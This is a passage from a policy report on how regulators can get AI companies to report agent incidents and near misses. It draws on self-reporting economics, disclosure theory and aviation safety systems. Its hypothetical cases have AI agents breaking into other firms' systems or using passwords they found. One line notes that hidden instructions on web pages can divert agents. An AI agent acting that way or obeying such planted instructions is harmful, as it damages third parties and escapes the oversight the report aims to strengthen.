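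Making reporting the cheaper choice is much harder for the near miss. Its disclosure cost is probably lower than $30 million, since nobody was hurt, but that helps only a little. With no fine for reporters, the highest tolerable q is p(1 + s/D), so if D were only $3 million, the limit would rise from about 2.1% to about 2.7%. Whenever the fine is small compared with the commercial loss, a report must be roughly as unlikely to become public as the hidden failure was. For near misses, the regulator must therefore almost never leak, or be able to raise p by hearing from the company's engineers.

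The regulator could also satisfy the condition by paying for reports. It would have to give the company in the example $23.8 million for each fully public report. But only a company knows its own D, and one whose true disclosure cost was $5 million would make almost $19 million from every failure it reported, so it might try less hard to prevent failures.

### Reporting in the laboratory

*An Investigation of Voluntary Discovery and Disclosure of Environmental Violations* (Murphy and Stranlund, 2005) tested the rule r = ps on 180 students in Massachusetts. Each student chose how likely an accident would be, and safer choices earned less money. Students were then audited 60% of the time and fined $2.50 if they had had an accident, so an accident cost $1.50 on average. In some treatments, students could commit in advance to reporting any accident in return for a different fine. Every student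 took part in every treatment.

| Fine for a reported accident | Expected accidents | Of which reported | Expected audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reporting option | 92 | – | 108 |
| $2.35 | 83 | 18 | 96 |
| $1.50 | 91 | 43 | 82 |
| $0.97 | 112 | 80 | 61 |

When the fine for reporting an accident was $1.50, where theory predicts no change in behaviour, the number of accidents hardly changed and the number of audits fell by about a quarter. This is good evidence for Kaplow and Shavell's central result. However, students reported fewer than half of the accidents at that fine. They reported most accidents only when the fine was well below the expected cost of staying silent, and accidents then rose by 22%.

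In 1993, Arun Malik predicted that self-reporting would lead to more punishments overall, but fewer for violations that the government had to uncover itself. Murphy and Stranlund found this pattern in their experiment. At $1.50, the expected number of fines rose from 55 to 72, of which only 29 followed an audit. Malik thought that punishing confessed violations was probably cheaper, because a firm that has admitted a violation supplies much of the evidence and is less likely to contest the penalty. This might save an AI regulator a lot of work, since proving what an agent did from a reluctant company's logs could take months.

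*Designing Self-Reporting Regimes to Encourage Truth Telling* (Friesen and Gangadharan, 2012) describes an experiment with 115 participants at an Australian university in which silence was plainly cheaper than reporting. Participants who reported an accident paid $12. Those who stayed silent had a 50% chance of being inspected and fined $15, so silence saved them $4.50 on average. Reporting took only a fifth off the fine even though the chance of detection was only a half, which resembles the modest discounts that Kaplow and Shavell complained about.

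Participants reported 15% of their accidents. Nearly half never reported one, and only 4% always did. Yet in a separate task, where they paid themselves from an envelope of coins for puzzles they had solved, with no apparent risk of detection, two-thirds took no more than they had earned. Many people who were honest about the coins were evidently willing to leave an accident unreported.

Participants who had to file a statement in every round, either "I had an accident" or "I did not have an accident", reported 20% of their accidents, compared with 10% among those who could choose whether to report. The money at stake was the same, so Friesen and Gangadharan attribute the gap to a dislike of telling an outright lie. The gap was widest among participants who had taken too many coins, who reported 5% of accidents when reporting was voluntary and 18% when it was compulsory.

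This modestly supports requiring companies to state regularly that they have had no reportable incidents, since a manager who would file away an engineer's note may hesitate to sign a false statement. But four in five accidents went unreported even under the compulsory rule. Companies also have lawyers to draft their statements, and the person who signs may not know about an incident.

### What companies told the EPA

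The best-studied example outside the laboratory is the US Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA) 1995 Audit Policy. According to Stafford's *Does Self-Policing Help the Environment?*, the policy reduces or eliminates civil penalties for violations that a facility finds through a documented self-audit, discloses, and corrects within 60 days. The reduction applies to the part of a fine that reflects how serious the violation was, not the part that recovers what the company gained by delaying or avoiding compliance costs.

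*Coerced Confessions* (Short and Toffel, 2008) analyzed data on use of the policy and found that facilities were more likely to disclose if they had recently faced an inspection or other enforcement measure, and if they had immunity from prosecution for what they disclosed. Both results fit the reporting condition, because recent enforcement presumably raises a company's estimate of p and immunity reduces the penalty for confessing. Leniency seems to work best on companies that expect to be inspected.

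*Corporate Self-Policing and the Environment* (2006), by contrast, found that inspections and enforcement did not make disclosure more likely. It compared all 551 companies that disclosed a violation under the policy between October 1998 and September 2000 with a random sample of 551 that had not used the policy but had been caught breaking an environmental law. This choice of comparison group may explain part of the disagreement. Companies that have been caught are probably inspected more often than most, which would hide any tendency of inspections to prompt disclosure. Short and Toffel's result is more plausible, but the question isn't settled.

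The same comparison found that large companies used the policy more than small ones, and that they tended to use it for failures to file required reports rather than for more serious violations of emission limits or permits. Murphy and Stranlund cite similar work by Alexander Pfaff and Chris Sanchirico, who found that the policy encouraged disclosures, but of minor violations compared with those that EPA inspections uncovered. This is what one would expect if D matters. News of a missing form does a company little harm, so a reduced fine can be enough to make reporting worthwhile, whereas news of an illegal discharge can bring lawsuits and anger neighbours, consequences that the EPA has no power to waive. An AI regulator that offered only lower fines might likewise receive many reports about late paperwork and few about agents breaking into other companies' systems.

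### Does leniency make companies careless?

Critics of leniency object that a company expecting a light penalty will spend less on preventing failures. This doesn't happen in Kaplow and Shavell's model, because a company that reports pays exactly what silence would have cost it on average. The objection is stronger in practice, where a regulator can't observe each company's p and has to set r somewhat below ps to be sure that most of them report. That margin weakens the incentive to prevent failures, as the students' extra accidents at $0.97 show.

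The cost of looking for failures makes the problem worse. In some of Murphy and Stranlund's treatments, students had to pay $0.20 to learn whether an accident had happened. The fine for a reported accident had to fall from $1.50 to $0.97 to make finding out and reporting as attractive as not knowing. The expected number of accidents was 98.5, compared with 91.7 when there was no reporting option. Most AI companies also have to pay to find their failures, since somebody has to read the logs.

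The option to report may make people more careless even when it gives them no financial reason to be. In Friesen and Gangadharan's experiment, participants chose the setting that made an accident certain 23% of the time before reporting was available and 33% of the time afterward, even though reporting cost more than staying silent. The rounds with reporting always came second, so boredom or experience might explain the increase.

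Some US states gave polluters that audited themselves a legal privilege, which protects the information in the audit. Some gave them immunity from penalties for the violations they disclosed. *Essays in Regulatory Economics* (Guerrero, 2011) found that privilege tended to reduce both pollution and government enforcement activity, while sweeping immunity increased toxic pollution and the need for inspections. In the reporting condition, privilege mainly reduces the damage that a company's own findings can do to it, and immunity sets r at or near zero. This suggests that a regulator should be more willing to protect audit information than to waive penalties.

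But confidentiality can also weaken deterrence. The hypothetical company with the $30 million disclosure cost expects to lose $6.2 million from an incident if it stays silent. Suppose the regulator charges nothing for reports and keeps nine out of ten confidential. The company will now report, and an incident will cost it only $3 million on average. A precaution that costs $200,000 and cuts the chance of an incident from 10% to 5% used to save the company $310,000 but now saves only $150,000, so the company will skip it. To restore the old incentive, the regulator would have to charge the company $3.2 million when it reports an incident, more than three times the maximum fine for concealment.

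A regulator therefore has reason to offer no more secrecy than it needs to. At a q of about 0.21, the company is willing to report and an incident still costs it $6.2 million, so its reason to take care is unchanged. The regulator can also raise s, the fine for silence, rather than lower the cost of reporting. Companies persuaded to report by a higher s have no less reason to prevent failures, and the higher fine costs little to administer because the regulator seldom has to impose it. A regulator that waives the penalty for a failure can still recover the money the company saved by skipping the tests, so that the company doesn't profit from carelessness.

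Some loss of deterrence may be worth accepting, because a report allows someone to repair the damage. Kaplow and Shavell mention in passing that early news of a toxic spill can make it easier to contain. Innes (1999), in *Remediation and self-reporting in optimal law enforcement*, adds this benefit to the theory. Firms that report always do any clean-up worth doing, while silent firms clean up only if they are caught. Innes also finds that self-reporting lets the government impose stiffer penalties on silent firms at no cost, and so achieve the same deterrence with less enforcement.

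In the haulage case, the clean-up consists of a new password and a warning to other developers. Suppose the warning would save those developers $27 million, as in the earlier illustration, and the break-in has a 2% chance of coming out by itself. The expected saving is then $540,000 if the company stays silent, and the full $27 million if it reports and the regulator passes the warning on. For a gain that large, a regulator could reasonably waive the whole $1 million fine, even if companies became slightly less careful as a result. It would still have to pass on the warning without revealing which company had supplied it.

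## Can a company stay silent, or avoid finding out, without giving itself away?

Silence gives a company away only if outsiders know that it has something to report. In 1981 two economists showed that when buyers know a seller has evidence they could check, they learn as much from its silence as from a confession. This mostly doesn't apply to AI companies, because outsiders can't tell whether a company has read its own logs. A company that fears what its logs contain can also choose not to read them.

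### Why silence should be revealing

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) explains the argument with boxes of apples. A box can hold up to 100 apples, and the seller knows how many are inside. The seller can't lie, because buyers can count the apples later, but may say nothing or something vague, such as "at least six". A seller with seven apples would say "at least seven" to get a higher price. Buyers who hear "at least six" therefore conclude that the box holds exactly six, and if the seller says nothing, they conclude that it is empty.

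Suppose five developers sell similar agents and have logged 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 break-ins over the past year. A supermarket chain wants the agent with the fewest. If all five developers keep quiet, the chain expects the average, four, from each. The developers with 0 and 2 break-ins do better by opening their logs. The three that are still silent now average six, so the developer with 4 opens its logs too. That leaves an average of seven, and the developer with 6 follows. Only the developer with 8 is still silent, and the chain can infer that it has the worst record. Economists call this unravelling.

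Milgrom (1981) reached the same result in *Good News and Bad News*, with regulators in mind as well as shoppers. If communication is free and a regulator can detect that a firm is withholding something, the regulator should assume that the missing information is very unfavourable, so the firm does best to disclose everything.

By this argument, a regulator would hardly need a reporting law. But the argument depends on disclosure harming a company only through the bad impression the facts make, and a company that opens its logs may also give evidence to litigants and ideas to rivals. It also depends on everyone knowing that the company is informed. Grossman's buyers know the seller has counted the apples, but a regulator doesn't know whether anyone has read the agent's logs.

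### How ignorance gives cover

*Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) examines why managers withhold information whose release would change only what investors think of the firm. In Dye's model, the manager may have learned nothing, and investors can't tell a manager who knows nothing from one who is hiding something. Some bad news therefore stays hidden, even if everyone reasons perfectly.

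Suppose an agent is worth anything from $0 to $9 million to the supermarket chain, depending on how safe it is, with every value equally likely. Three developers in four have studied their logs and know their agent's value. The rest don't know it, and can't prove that they don't. In equilibrium, informed developers disclose their agent's value if it is above $3 million, and all other developers stay silent. Half of the silent developers don't know their agents' value, which is $4.5 million on average. The other half know the value and are hiding it, and their agents are worth $1.5 million on average. The chain can't tell the two groups apart, so it pays $3 million for any silent developer's agent. At that price, no informed developer would gain by switching between disclosure and silence.

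The general rule for the cutoff, z, comes from Jung and Kwon, who developed Dye's model in 1988. Gietzmann and Ostaszewski (2012), in *Why managers with low forecast precision select high disclosure intensity*, set it out in a form equivalent to

(1 − k)(μ − z) = k ∫ F(x) dx

Here k is the chance that a developer is informed, μ is the average value of an agent, F(x) is the share of agents worth x or less, and the integral runs from 0 to z. The left side is what uninformed developers lose because buyers suspect them, and the right side is what concealers gain from the buyers' doubt. The two must be equal, so the concealers gain at the expense of the uninformed developers.

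The next table applies the rule to the same example with better-informed developers.

| Developers that know their agent's value | Agents concealed if worth less than | Share of all developers that conceal | Share of silent developers that conceal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | $3 million | 25% | 50% |
| 96% | $1.5 million | 16% | 80% |
| 99% | $0.8 million | 9% | 90% |

Even a few uninformed developers make it possible for many more to conceal what they know. When only one developer in a hundred is uninformed, nine in a hundred still stay silent and pass as uninformed. But silence also becomes much stronger evidence of concealment as uninformed developers become rarer, which helps a regulator decide whom to inspect.

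Penalties for silence don't always increase disclosure. *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* (Dye, 2017) models a seller who owes damages to buyers if caught withholding an estimate. The seller discloses less often when the damages or the chance of being caught rise, probably because buyers who expect compensation will pay more for a silent seller's asset. A fine paid to the state gives buyers nothing, so the result isn't evidence against higher fines for concealment. It does suggest caution about relying on customers' lawsuits to deter concealment.

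### What a regulator can infer from hearing nothing

Incident reporting is also harder than selling apples because a company that has had a year without incidents has nothing to report, while a seller with a full box has the most to show.

Suppose that 40 of 100 developers had an agent break into somebody's system last year. Half of the 40 noticed, and half of those reported it. The regulator gets 10 reports. Of the 90 developers that stay silent, 60 had no break-in, 20 had one without noticing, and 10 are hiding one. If the regulator suspected every silent developer of hiding a break-in, it would be wrong about eight in nine. Even if all 40 had noticed and half had reported, 60 of the 80 silent developers would have had no break-in, and only 20 would be hiding one.

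Unravelling can start only if companies that had no incidents can offer evidence of it. A signed statement isn't enough, because a company that never looked for incidents could honestly sign one. A more useful report would give how many hours the company's agents ran, what share of their logs it kept, who searched those logs and what they searched for. A careful company could provide this easily. A company that had incidents would have to admit what it found, leave a gap or falsify a record that an inspector could check.

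A regulator is also less free than a buyer to act on suspicion. The supermarket chain can offer less for an agent whose developer won't open its logs. A regulator usually needs evidence of a violation before it can fine anyone, so it can mostly use suspicion only to choose where to inspect.

### When a company can tell only some lies

Evidence rules out some of a company's lies, but not all of them. A company whose agent wrecked a haulage firm's database can't deny that something happened, but it may be able to call it a minor intrusion. *Partially Verifiable Information and Mechanism Design* (Green and Laffont, 1986) shows that the revelation principle can fail in such cases, meaning that some results are achievable only under rules that lead some participants to lie.

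Strausz (2017), in *Mechanism Design with Partially Verifiable Information*, restates their example, which has the same structure as this one. A company that had a serious break-in can admit it or call it minor. A company that had a minor break-in can admit it or say it had none. A company that had none can only say so. The regulator wants to suspend only the agents responsible for serious break-ins, and every company would rather keep its agents running.

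A regulator can suspend only the agents of companies that had a serious break-in by suspending the agent of any company that reports a break-in, serious or minor. Companies with a serious break-in can't deny that a break-in happened, so they lose their agents. Companies with a minor one deny it and keep theirs, which means that every one of them lies. To get them to tell the truth, the regulator would have to spare any company that reported a minor break-in, but companies with serious break-ins would then report minor ones to avoid suspension.

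The usual proof fails because it assumes that a participant who imitates another could already have sent the other's message under the old rules. Under the suspension rule, companies with minor break-ins send the message "none", which a company with a serious break-in can't send. If the regulator instead asks every company to report the truth, those with minor break-ins say "minor", and a company with a serious break-in can say that too. Green and Laffont showed that the principle still holds if a company able to pass for a second type can also pass for any type the second can pass for. Singh and Wittman (2001) suggest that this condition may be too restrictive. In *Little Green Lies*, Munro (2016) finds that the best incentive scheme in environmental regulation may leave some participants sending false messages.

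The suspension rule can lead to good enforcement decisions and still make the incident database useless, because it leaves the regulator with no record of any minor break-in. That may not matter to an economist who cares only about the final decisions, but it should matter to a safety regulator, which would look to those records for warnings of the next serious break-in.

Strausz proposes fixing this by letting the rules specify the evidence a company must present as well as the outcome. In the example, the regulator would spare a company that reports a minor break-in if it also produces evidence that a company with a serious one couldn't, such as the haulage firm's server records showing that the agent changed nothing. With evidence requirements like this, rules under which companies report truthfully can achieve whatever any other rules can. If a company can refuse to hand over the evidence,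 the regulator also needs a penalty for refusal that every kind of company dislikes, such as a large enough fine. Incident forms could apply this idea by asking for the document that a worse offender couldn't supply.

### Choosing not to know

A company decides how hard to look for its own failures, and a duty to report them can lead it to look less hard. So far, this report has assumed that each company either knows about its failures or doesn't, without considering that choice.

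In the earlier example, agents are worth between $0 and $9 million. Suppose that studying the logs costs less than $2 million for three developers in four and more for the others. If disclosure is voluntary, a developer that studies its logs has a two-in-three chance of finding that its agent is worth more than $3 million. It then discloses this and sells the agent for $6 million on average. Otherwise it stays silent and gets $3 million. Its average revenue is therefore $5 million, compared with $3 million for a developer that doesn't look. Three developers in four look, because it costs them less than the $2 million they gain.

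If a law requires developers to disclose whatever they know, and they all obey, a silent developer must be one that hasn't looked. The chain therefore pays it the average value, $4.5 million. A developer that looks has to reveal the result, good or bad, so it also gets $4.5 million on average. Looking no longer raises a developer's expected payment, so no developer pays to do it.

Only $0.5 million of the lost $2 million came from being able to hide a bad result. The other $1.5 million came from escaping the suspicion that silent developers used to face. Because the law now forbids concealing results, developers that avoid finding out no longer face that suspicion.

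Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, prove a more general version. In their model, sellers set their own prices, so knowing the risk is still worth something to them under a duty to disclose, but always less than under voluntary disclosure. Either regime can be better for society. Matthews and Postlewaite (1984), in *The Economics of Quality Testing and Disclosure*, earlier studied sellers who can test at no cost. If testing were free in the example, every developer would look under voluntary disclosure, and unravelling would expose the worst, whereas none would have a reason to look under the duty.

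The argument is weaker against incident reporting than it first appears. Polinsky and Shavell say voluntary disclosure helps because more good news reaches consumers, who then buy safe products they would otherwise have avoided. A safety regulator mainly wants the bad news, which companies keep to themselves under voluntary disclosure anyway. Polinsky and Shavell say that if a government could perfectly control how much firms investigate, it should require disclosure too. Their result is therefore a reason to combine a duty to report with a duty to investigate. However, companies that investigate and say nothing may still fix what they find. The model omits this benefit because its firms choose their precautions before learning the risk. If a reporting duty discourages investigation, some of those fixes won't happen.

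Other work disagrees about sellers' incentives. Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, finds that voluntary disclosure makes people investigate too much and that requiring sellers to disclose is desirable. In the example, developers spend up to $2 million each to find out which agents are safe, mostly to avoid suspicion, and the search itself makes no agent safer. But *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* shows that mandatory disclosure is no longer ideal when owners know more than buyers before investigating. AI companies are often in that position. The engineer who remembers something similar from the spring has a fair idea of what a search would find, and a company with such a hunch has the most to gain from not searching.

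Polinsky and Shavell show that the two disclosure regimes become equivalent under strict liability, which makes a company pay for the harm its product does whether or not it was careless. Consumers then don't need to know the risk, because they will be compensated. The regimes are not equivalent under a negligence rule, which holds only careless companies liable. Strict liability is attractive for AI incidents because ignorance is no defence. But somebody still has to notice the harm and trace it to the company, and strict liability doesn't apply to near misses, because they cause no harm.

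### Monitoring that creates evidence

Searching for failures can also make them easier for others to discover. *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* (Arlen, 1994) raised this problem for companies that are liable for their employees' crimes. Monitoring employees prevents some crimes but also produces evidence of the rest, so a company may decide that it is better off monitoring less.

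Suppose a company's agents commit 10 break-ins a year. Each has a 2% chance of becoming known, which would cost the company $5 million, so the company expects to lose $1 million a year. A monitoring system would cut the number of break-ins to six, but it would also create alerts and records that a court could demand or a departing employee could describe. If these raised the chance of each break-in becoming known to 10%, the expected loss would rise to $3 million a year. The company would be $2 million a year worse off, even before paying for the system. In general, monitoring lowers the company's expected loss only if it cuts the number of failures by a larger factor than it raises the chance that each one becomes known.

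In a 2000 analysis of the same difficulty in environmental self-audits, Pfaff and Sanchirico argued that fines should depend on how hard a firm had looked for its violations. A regulator can't easily observe effort, so they suggested relying on signs of it, such as whether the firm disclosed the violation or had begun to correct it. In the example, the loss from each discovered break-in would have to fall from $5 million to about $1.7 million for a company that monitors its agents. The regulator can reduce the loss that far if most of the $5 million is a fine, but not if most of it comes from lawsuits and lost customers.

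Legal privilege for audits instead affects the chance of discovery, which may partly explain why pollution tended to fall in the US states that granted it.

It is hard to say how common any of this is among AI companies. Kolt and colleagues, and Arnold and Llerena, warned that disclosure duties could discourage testing, but these were predictions. The economic work above is about product sellers, polluters and employers. Better evidence would show how long developers keep their agents' logs, how much of the logs anyone reads, and whether either figure fell when a reporting duty took effect.

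### Duties to look

The obvious reply to strategic ignorance is to penalise it. The size of the penalty depends heavily on when the regulator applies it.

The same hypothetical company expects to lose $6.2 million from a hidden incident that has a 20% chance of coming out. Under a law that fines only knowing concealment, it would avoid the $1 million fine if it never learned of the incident, and its expected loss would fall to $6 million. Suppose a yearly search of its logs costs $100,000 and has a 10% chance of finding an incident. On average, searching then costs the company $120,000 more than not searching, which is the $100,000 for the search plus 10% of the $200,000 that knowing adds to its expected loss.

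A regulator could wait for incidents to come out and fine companies that hadn't searched. An incident at this company would come out one year in fifty, so the fine would have to be $6 million. A near miss, with a 2% chance of coming out, would do so one year in 500, and the fine would have to be $51 million. Alternatively, the regulator could visit one company in ten each year and ask only whether it had kept its logs and searched them. A fine of $1.2 million would then be enough in both cases. Checking that a search took place is much easier than finding the failure, and can be done even when nothing has gone wrong.

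Such visits would also make silence more revealing. Dye's *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures* finds that firms withhold less when investors are more likely to know whether the firm has received information. Once a company has proved to an inspector that it searched its logs, the regulator can no longer attribute its silence to not having searched.

The difficulty is specifying the search. Polinsky and Shavell give two examples of how narrow testing duties can be. US rules require bicycle makers to test brakes for a rider of 150 pounds, but not for a heavier one. Mattress makers must test for resistance to a flame for 30 minutes, but not how toxic the smoke is. If the regulator lets companies choose the test, they may choose an uninformative one. *Test Design and Minimum Standards* (DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2019) predicts that simple pass/fail tests will dominate when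 sellers decide what information to produce, and that a planner could improve the outcome by raising the standard for passing. An AI company told to "review agent activity" might run a filter that catches only the crudest break-ins, and truthfully report finding no break-ins.

A duty to keep logs is easier to write, and *Underwriting the Agent Economy* is a good guide to what the logs should cover. To reconstruct an agent's failure, an investigator needs the prompts, the data that came back from other software, each action the agent took and, ideally, its intermediate reasoning. A web page can contain hidden instructions that divert an agent, and the page's owner may change or delete it before anyone investigates. The log therefore has to preserve the content the agent read, not just its address.

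Companies also have commercial reasons to search for incidents. Suppose half of the incidents a search finds would otherwise happen again. Preventing those repeats is worth $300,000 a year to the hypothetical company, and searching costs it $120,000, so it will search even without a legal duty. For near misses with a 2% chance of becoming public, the same calculation values prevention at only $30,000. Self-interest should therefore make companies fairly diligent about failures that customers or journalists would notice, and much less diligent about those they probably wouldn't, such as an agent using a stranger's password.

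Insurance might close part of this gap. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* recommends that insurers include logging, including logs of near misses, in the standards they expect policyholders to meet. Without such records, claims assessors have "little more than the policyholder's own narrative". A company that wants cover would then have to keep evidence it might otherwise prefer not to have. This would affect only companies that buy the insurance, and the market for it is still new.

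### When lawyers run the investigation

A company that does investigate can still limit what it puts in writing. After a cyberattack, companies often have a lawyer coordinate the response. In the United States, confidential communications made to obtain legal advice are generally protected from disclosure in court, and so is much of the material that lawyers prepare for a lawsuit. An analysis of how the facts are connected may therefore be protected, though the facts themselves aren't.

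*Underwriting the Agent Economy* reports that insurers and policyholders trying to limit their liability sometimes prefer lawyers to safety engineers. They then bury forensic findings to avoid creating evidence of negligence, and other companies don't learn from them. The paper argues there is no reason to think AI will be immune. That is plausible, since the same kinds of companies would face the same courts, but it is inferred from cyber insurance, not observed among AI developers.

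In the haulage case, a lawyer might tell the four engineers to stop discussing the break-in in the chat channel and ask an outside specialist to report by telephone. The company would learn enough to stop the agent from using passwords it finds, but it would have no written account of why the agent used them or whether the episode in the spring had the same cause. If the regulator later asked for the company's analysis, the company could truthfully reply that none existed. Its own engineers would also know less, and the next team to build an agent might repeat the mistake.

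Audit privilege can encourage a company to write down its findings, but lawyers discourage this when they aren't sure the privilege will hold. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* recommends that governments adjust liability and the rules on what litigants can demand, so that companies have less reason to bury or destroy incident data. It also recommends that insurers encourage or require a structured forensic report before they settle a major claim. An insurer can insist on the report because the company wants its claim paid. But a liability insurer pays when the company loses in court, so it has its own reasons to keep the report from the regulator.

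## Why do pilots report their own near misses?

Pilots in the United States report their own near misses mainly because a report can protect their licence and the authorities can rarely use it against them. They send it to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which NASA runs for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the agency that licenses and disciplines pilots. Pilots call the report a "get out of jail free card", according to General Aviation News (2025). The system produces voluntary accounts of failures that harmed nobody, which are what an AI regulator would most like to have.

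### A warning that stayed inside one airline

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 was approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, in cloud. The crew misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control, descended too early and hit a mountaintop, killing everyone on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts that United warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines.

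The FAA started a reporting programme in spring 1975. According to *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, an article from the pilots' association AOPA, the FAA recognised that pilots would be reluctant to confide in the agency that punishes them. In August 1975 it agreed that NASA, which has no power over pilots' licences, would receive and analyse the reports instead. ASRS opened in April 1976. This arrangement largely solves the problem that a regulator can't bind itself to keep a promise, because the FAA can't punish a pilot over a report it never sees.

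The system received about 400 reports a month in its early days. By 2023 the monthly average was 8,841, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, and it now generally exceeds 10,000. The system has received over 2.3 million reports since 1976.

### What each protection is for

FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), an official circular, sets out the terms. Each feature removes a different cost of reporting.

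| Feature | Cost that it removes |
|---|---|
| NASA receives the report, and the FAA promises not to ask for it | The report can't start an FAA investigation |
| A regulation bars the FAA from using the report, or anything derived from it, in enforcement | Pilots don't supply evidence against themselves |
| NASA deletes names and destroys the original | Employers, litigants and journalists can't trace the reporter |
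| NASA stamps the strip bearing the reporter's name and returns it, keeping no copy | Pilots can prove that they reported without NASA holding a list of who did |
| The FAA waives fines and suspensions | Pilots keep flying even if the FAA learns of the violation from someone else |

The waiver has four conditions. The violation must have been inadvertent. It must not involve a crime, an accident or evidence that the pilot is unqualified or incompetent. The FAA must not have found the pilot in violation of its rules in the previous five years. The pilot must prove that they sent the report to NASA within ten days of the violation, or of the date when they knew or should have known of it. A pilot therefore can't safely wait to see whether the FAA has noticed. The FAA may record a finding of violation even when all four conditions hold.

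Reports of accidents and crimes get no protection, and NASA forwards them to the authorities with the reporter's name attached. The system therefore protects only reports of near misses and lesser mistakes.

The reporting condition takes a simpler form for a pilot. Let p be the chance that the FAA learns of a violation from another source, such as a controller. Let s be what a suspension would cost the pilot, and D the other consequences of being caught, such as a mark on the record. Silence costs p(s + D) on average. Reporting costs pD, plus the trouble of filling in the form, t. A pilot who meets the conditions should therefore report whenever

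t < ps

D drops out because reporting doesn't make exposure more likely. If a suspension would cost a pilot $30,000 in lost pay and the chance of being caught is 2%, the report is worth $600 to the pilot, which easily justifies the hour it takes to write. In the earlier example of a company with a near miss, the same 2% chance made it almost hopeless to expect a report.

This is more generous than Kaplow and Shavell's rule, under which a reporter would pay ps, so in theory it should make pilots less careful. The conditions limit this effect, because deliberate violations don't qualify and a finding of violation appears to rule out another waiver for five years. Even without a penalty, pilots have a reason to be careful because they may die in a crash, as Tamuz (2004) points out in *Understanding Accident Precursors*.

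### What happened when Denmark changed the rules

In 1997 Denmark's freedom of information law forced its aviation regulator to reveal the contents of pilots' and airlines' reports. In 1998 the regulator received half as many reports as in 1996, according to *Learning from Incidents* (Christensen, 2007), a presentation by one of the regulator's directors. In 2000 the chairman of the air traffic controllers' association described on national television what stopped controllers from reporting, and parliament took up the matter.

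A law that took effect in August 2001 made reporting compulsory and barred the authorities from disclosing reports or using them to prosecute people. People have to file their reports within 72 hours. The immunity doesn't cover accidents, sabotage or negligence due to substance abuse.

Controllers filed 980 reports in the first year after the reform, up from 15 the year before, according to Global Aviation Information Network's *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004). Reports of losses of separation, in which aircraft come closer together than the rules allow, rose from 15 to between 40 and 50. Controllers had apparently reported only losses of separation before the reform, and most of the new reports described less serious events. Pilots had already been more willing to report, and their reports rose by over 75%, according to Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive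 Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003). Reporting stayed high, with the regulator receiving 3,617 reports of all kinds in 2002 and still averaging about 3,700 a year in early 2007.

The reform introduced a duty to report, secrecy and immunity together, so it is hard to say which mattered most. The air traffic control company also briefed its controllers at length, let them report from any computer and had six investigators and recording specialists tell them what came of their reports. The fall in reporting in 1998 is better evidence about secrecy, because the forced disclosure is the only change Christensen mentions.

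In other countries too, the safety researchers Dekker and Laursen found that reports increased greatly wherever a system became confidential, and fell sharply or stopped when courts threatened to expose the reporters. In the Netherlands, police prosecuted three air traffic controllers in 2000 over a runway incident at Schiphol, and Flight International cited the effect on reporting there as evidence that punishment makes people keep quiet.

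### When a computer does the reporting

Michal Tamuz, who has studied aviation reporting since the 1980s, compares reporting systems by what happens to the people who report. If a pilot nearly collides with another aircraft and reports it to the FAA's own near-collision system, the FAA can use that report to take action against the pilot. A pilot who reports the same event to ASRS instead may qualify for immunity. Tamuz concludes that the number of reports varies with what people think they will gain or lose by reporting, so it is a poor guide to how many dangerous events occur.

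Data from US air traffic control can show how much people leave out when they report their own errors. For years the FAA relied on controllers to report their "operational errors", such as letting two aircraft flying between airports come closer than the required five miles. In 1983 the NTSB, which investigates transport accidents, compared radar data with the files and found losses of separation that nobody had reported. The FAA then installed a program that recorded every such loss at its en route centres, which handle aircraft between airports. Controllers called it the "snitch patch". Terminal facilities, which handle aircraft near airports, still relied on controllers' reports. *Incident Data and Aviation Safety* (Oster and Zorn, 1989) gives the figures for both kinds of facility and dates the program to 1984, though Tamuz puts it in 1986.

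| Year | Errors recorded en route | Errors recorded at terminals |
|---|---|---|
| 1982 | 164 | 188 |
| 1983 | 429 | 292 |
| 1984 | 1,497 | 388 |
| 1985 | 992 | 409 |
| 1986 | 808 | 395 |
| 1987 | 820 | 401 |

Between 1983 and 1984, recorded errors rose three and a half times en route but only by a third at terminals, while air traffic operations grew by 8%. Most of the en route increase must therefore be errors that would previously have gone unreported, although the count had already more than doubled in 1983, when the FAA was paying closer attention. Oster and Zorn believe most of the newly recorded errors were minor.

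The program also changed how controllers worked. They found it hard to tell five miles from slightly less on their screens, so they kept aircraft much further apart than the rules required. From 1986 new software drew a five-mile halo around each aircraft, and controllers could close the gaps again. Some of the fall after 1984 therefore came from a real change in behaviour. Unlike an immunity scheme, automatic detection doesn't let people decide what to tell, which gives them a strong reason to avoid the event itself.

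But a radar record can't show why a crew or controller made a mistake. Tamuz describes this as a trade-off between reliable counts and rich information. Pilots' reports to ASRS revealed that even drinking coffee in the cockpit could be a dangerous distraction, which automatic systems weren't designed to detect. Those reports contributed to the "sterile cockpit" rule of 1981. Automatic systems also miss any event their designers left out of the definition. Definitions can limit what people report too. Controllers didn't report a near miss over New York's La Guardia airport, according to Tamuz, because it fell outside the formal definition of an operational error.

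### How many near misses are there?

Aviation accidents are too rare to teach much by themselves, and disputes over liability can hide what caused them. But a near miss leaves "a live crew and an intact aircraft to tell the story", as the US safety official Bobbie Allen put it in 1966.

Near misses greatly outnumber accidents, but the published ratios measure different things. In Claims Journal's *Airlines Aren’t Learning Enough From Near Misses* (2016), the researcher Peter Madsen says that crews make at least one potentially hazardous error on 68% of airline flights, and that very few of these errors lead to an accident. Madsen attributes the figure only to "studies", and it includes errors much less serious than the near misses that reach the news. An official at Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, gave FlightGlobal an informed guess that probably more than ten incidents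 go unreported for every one a controller reports.

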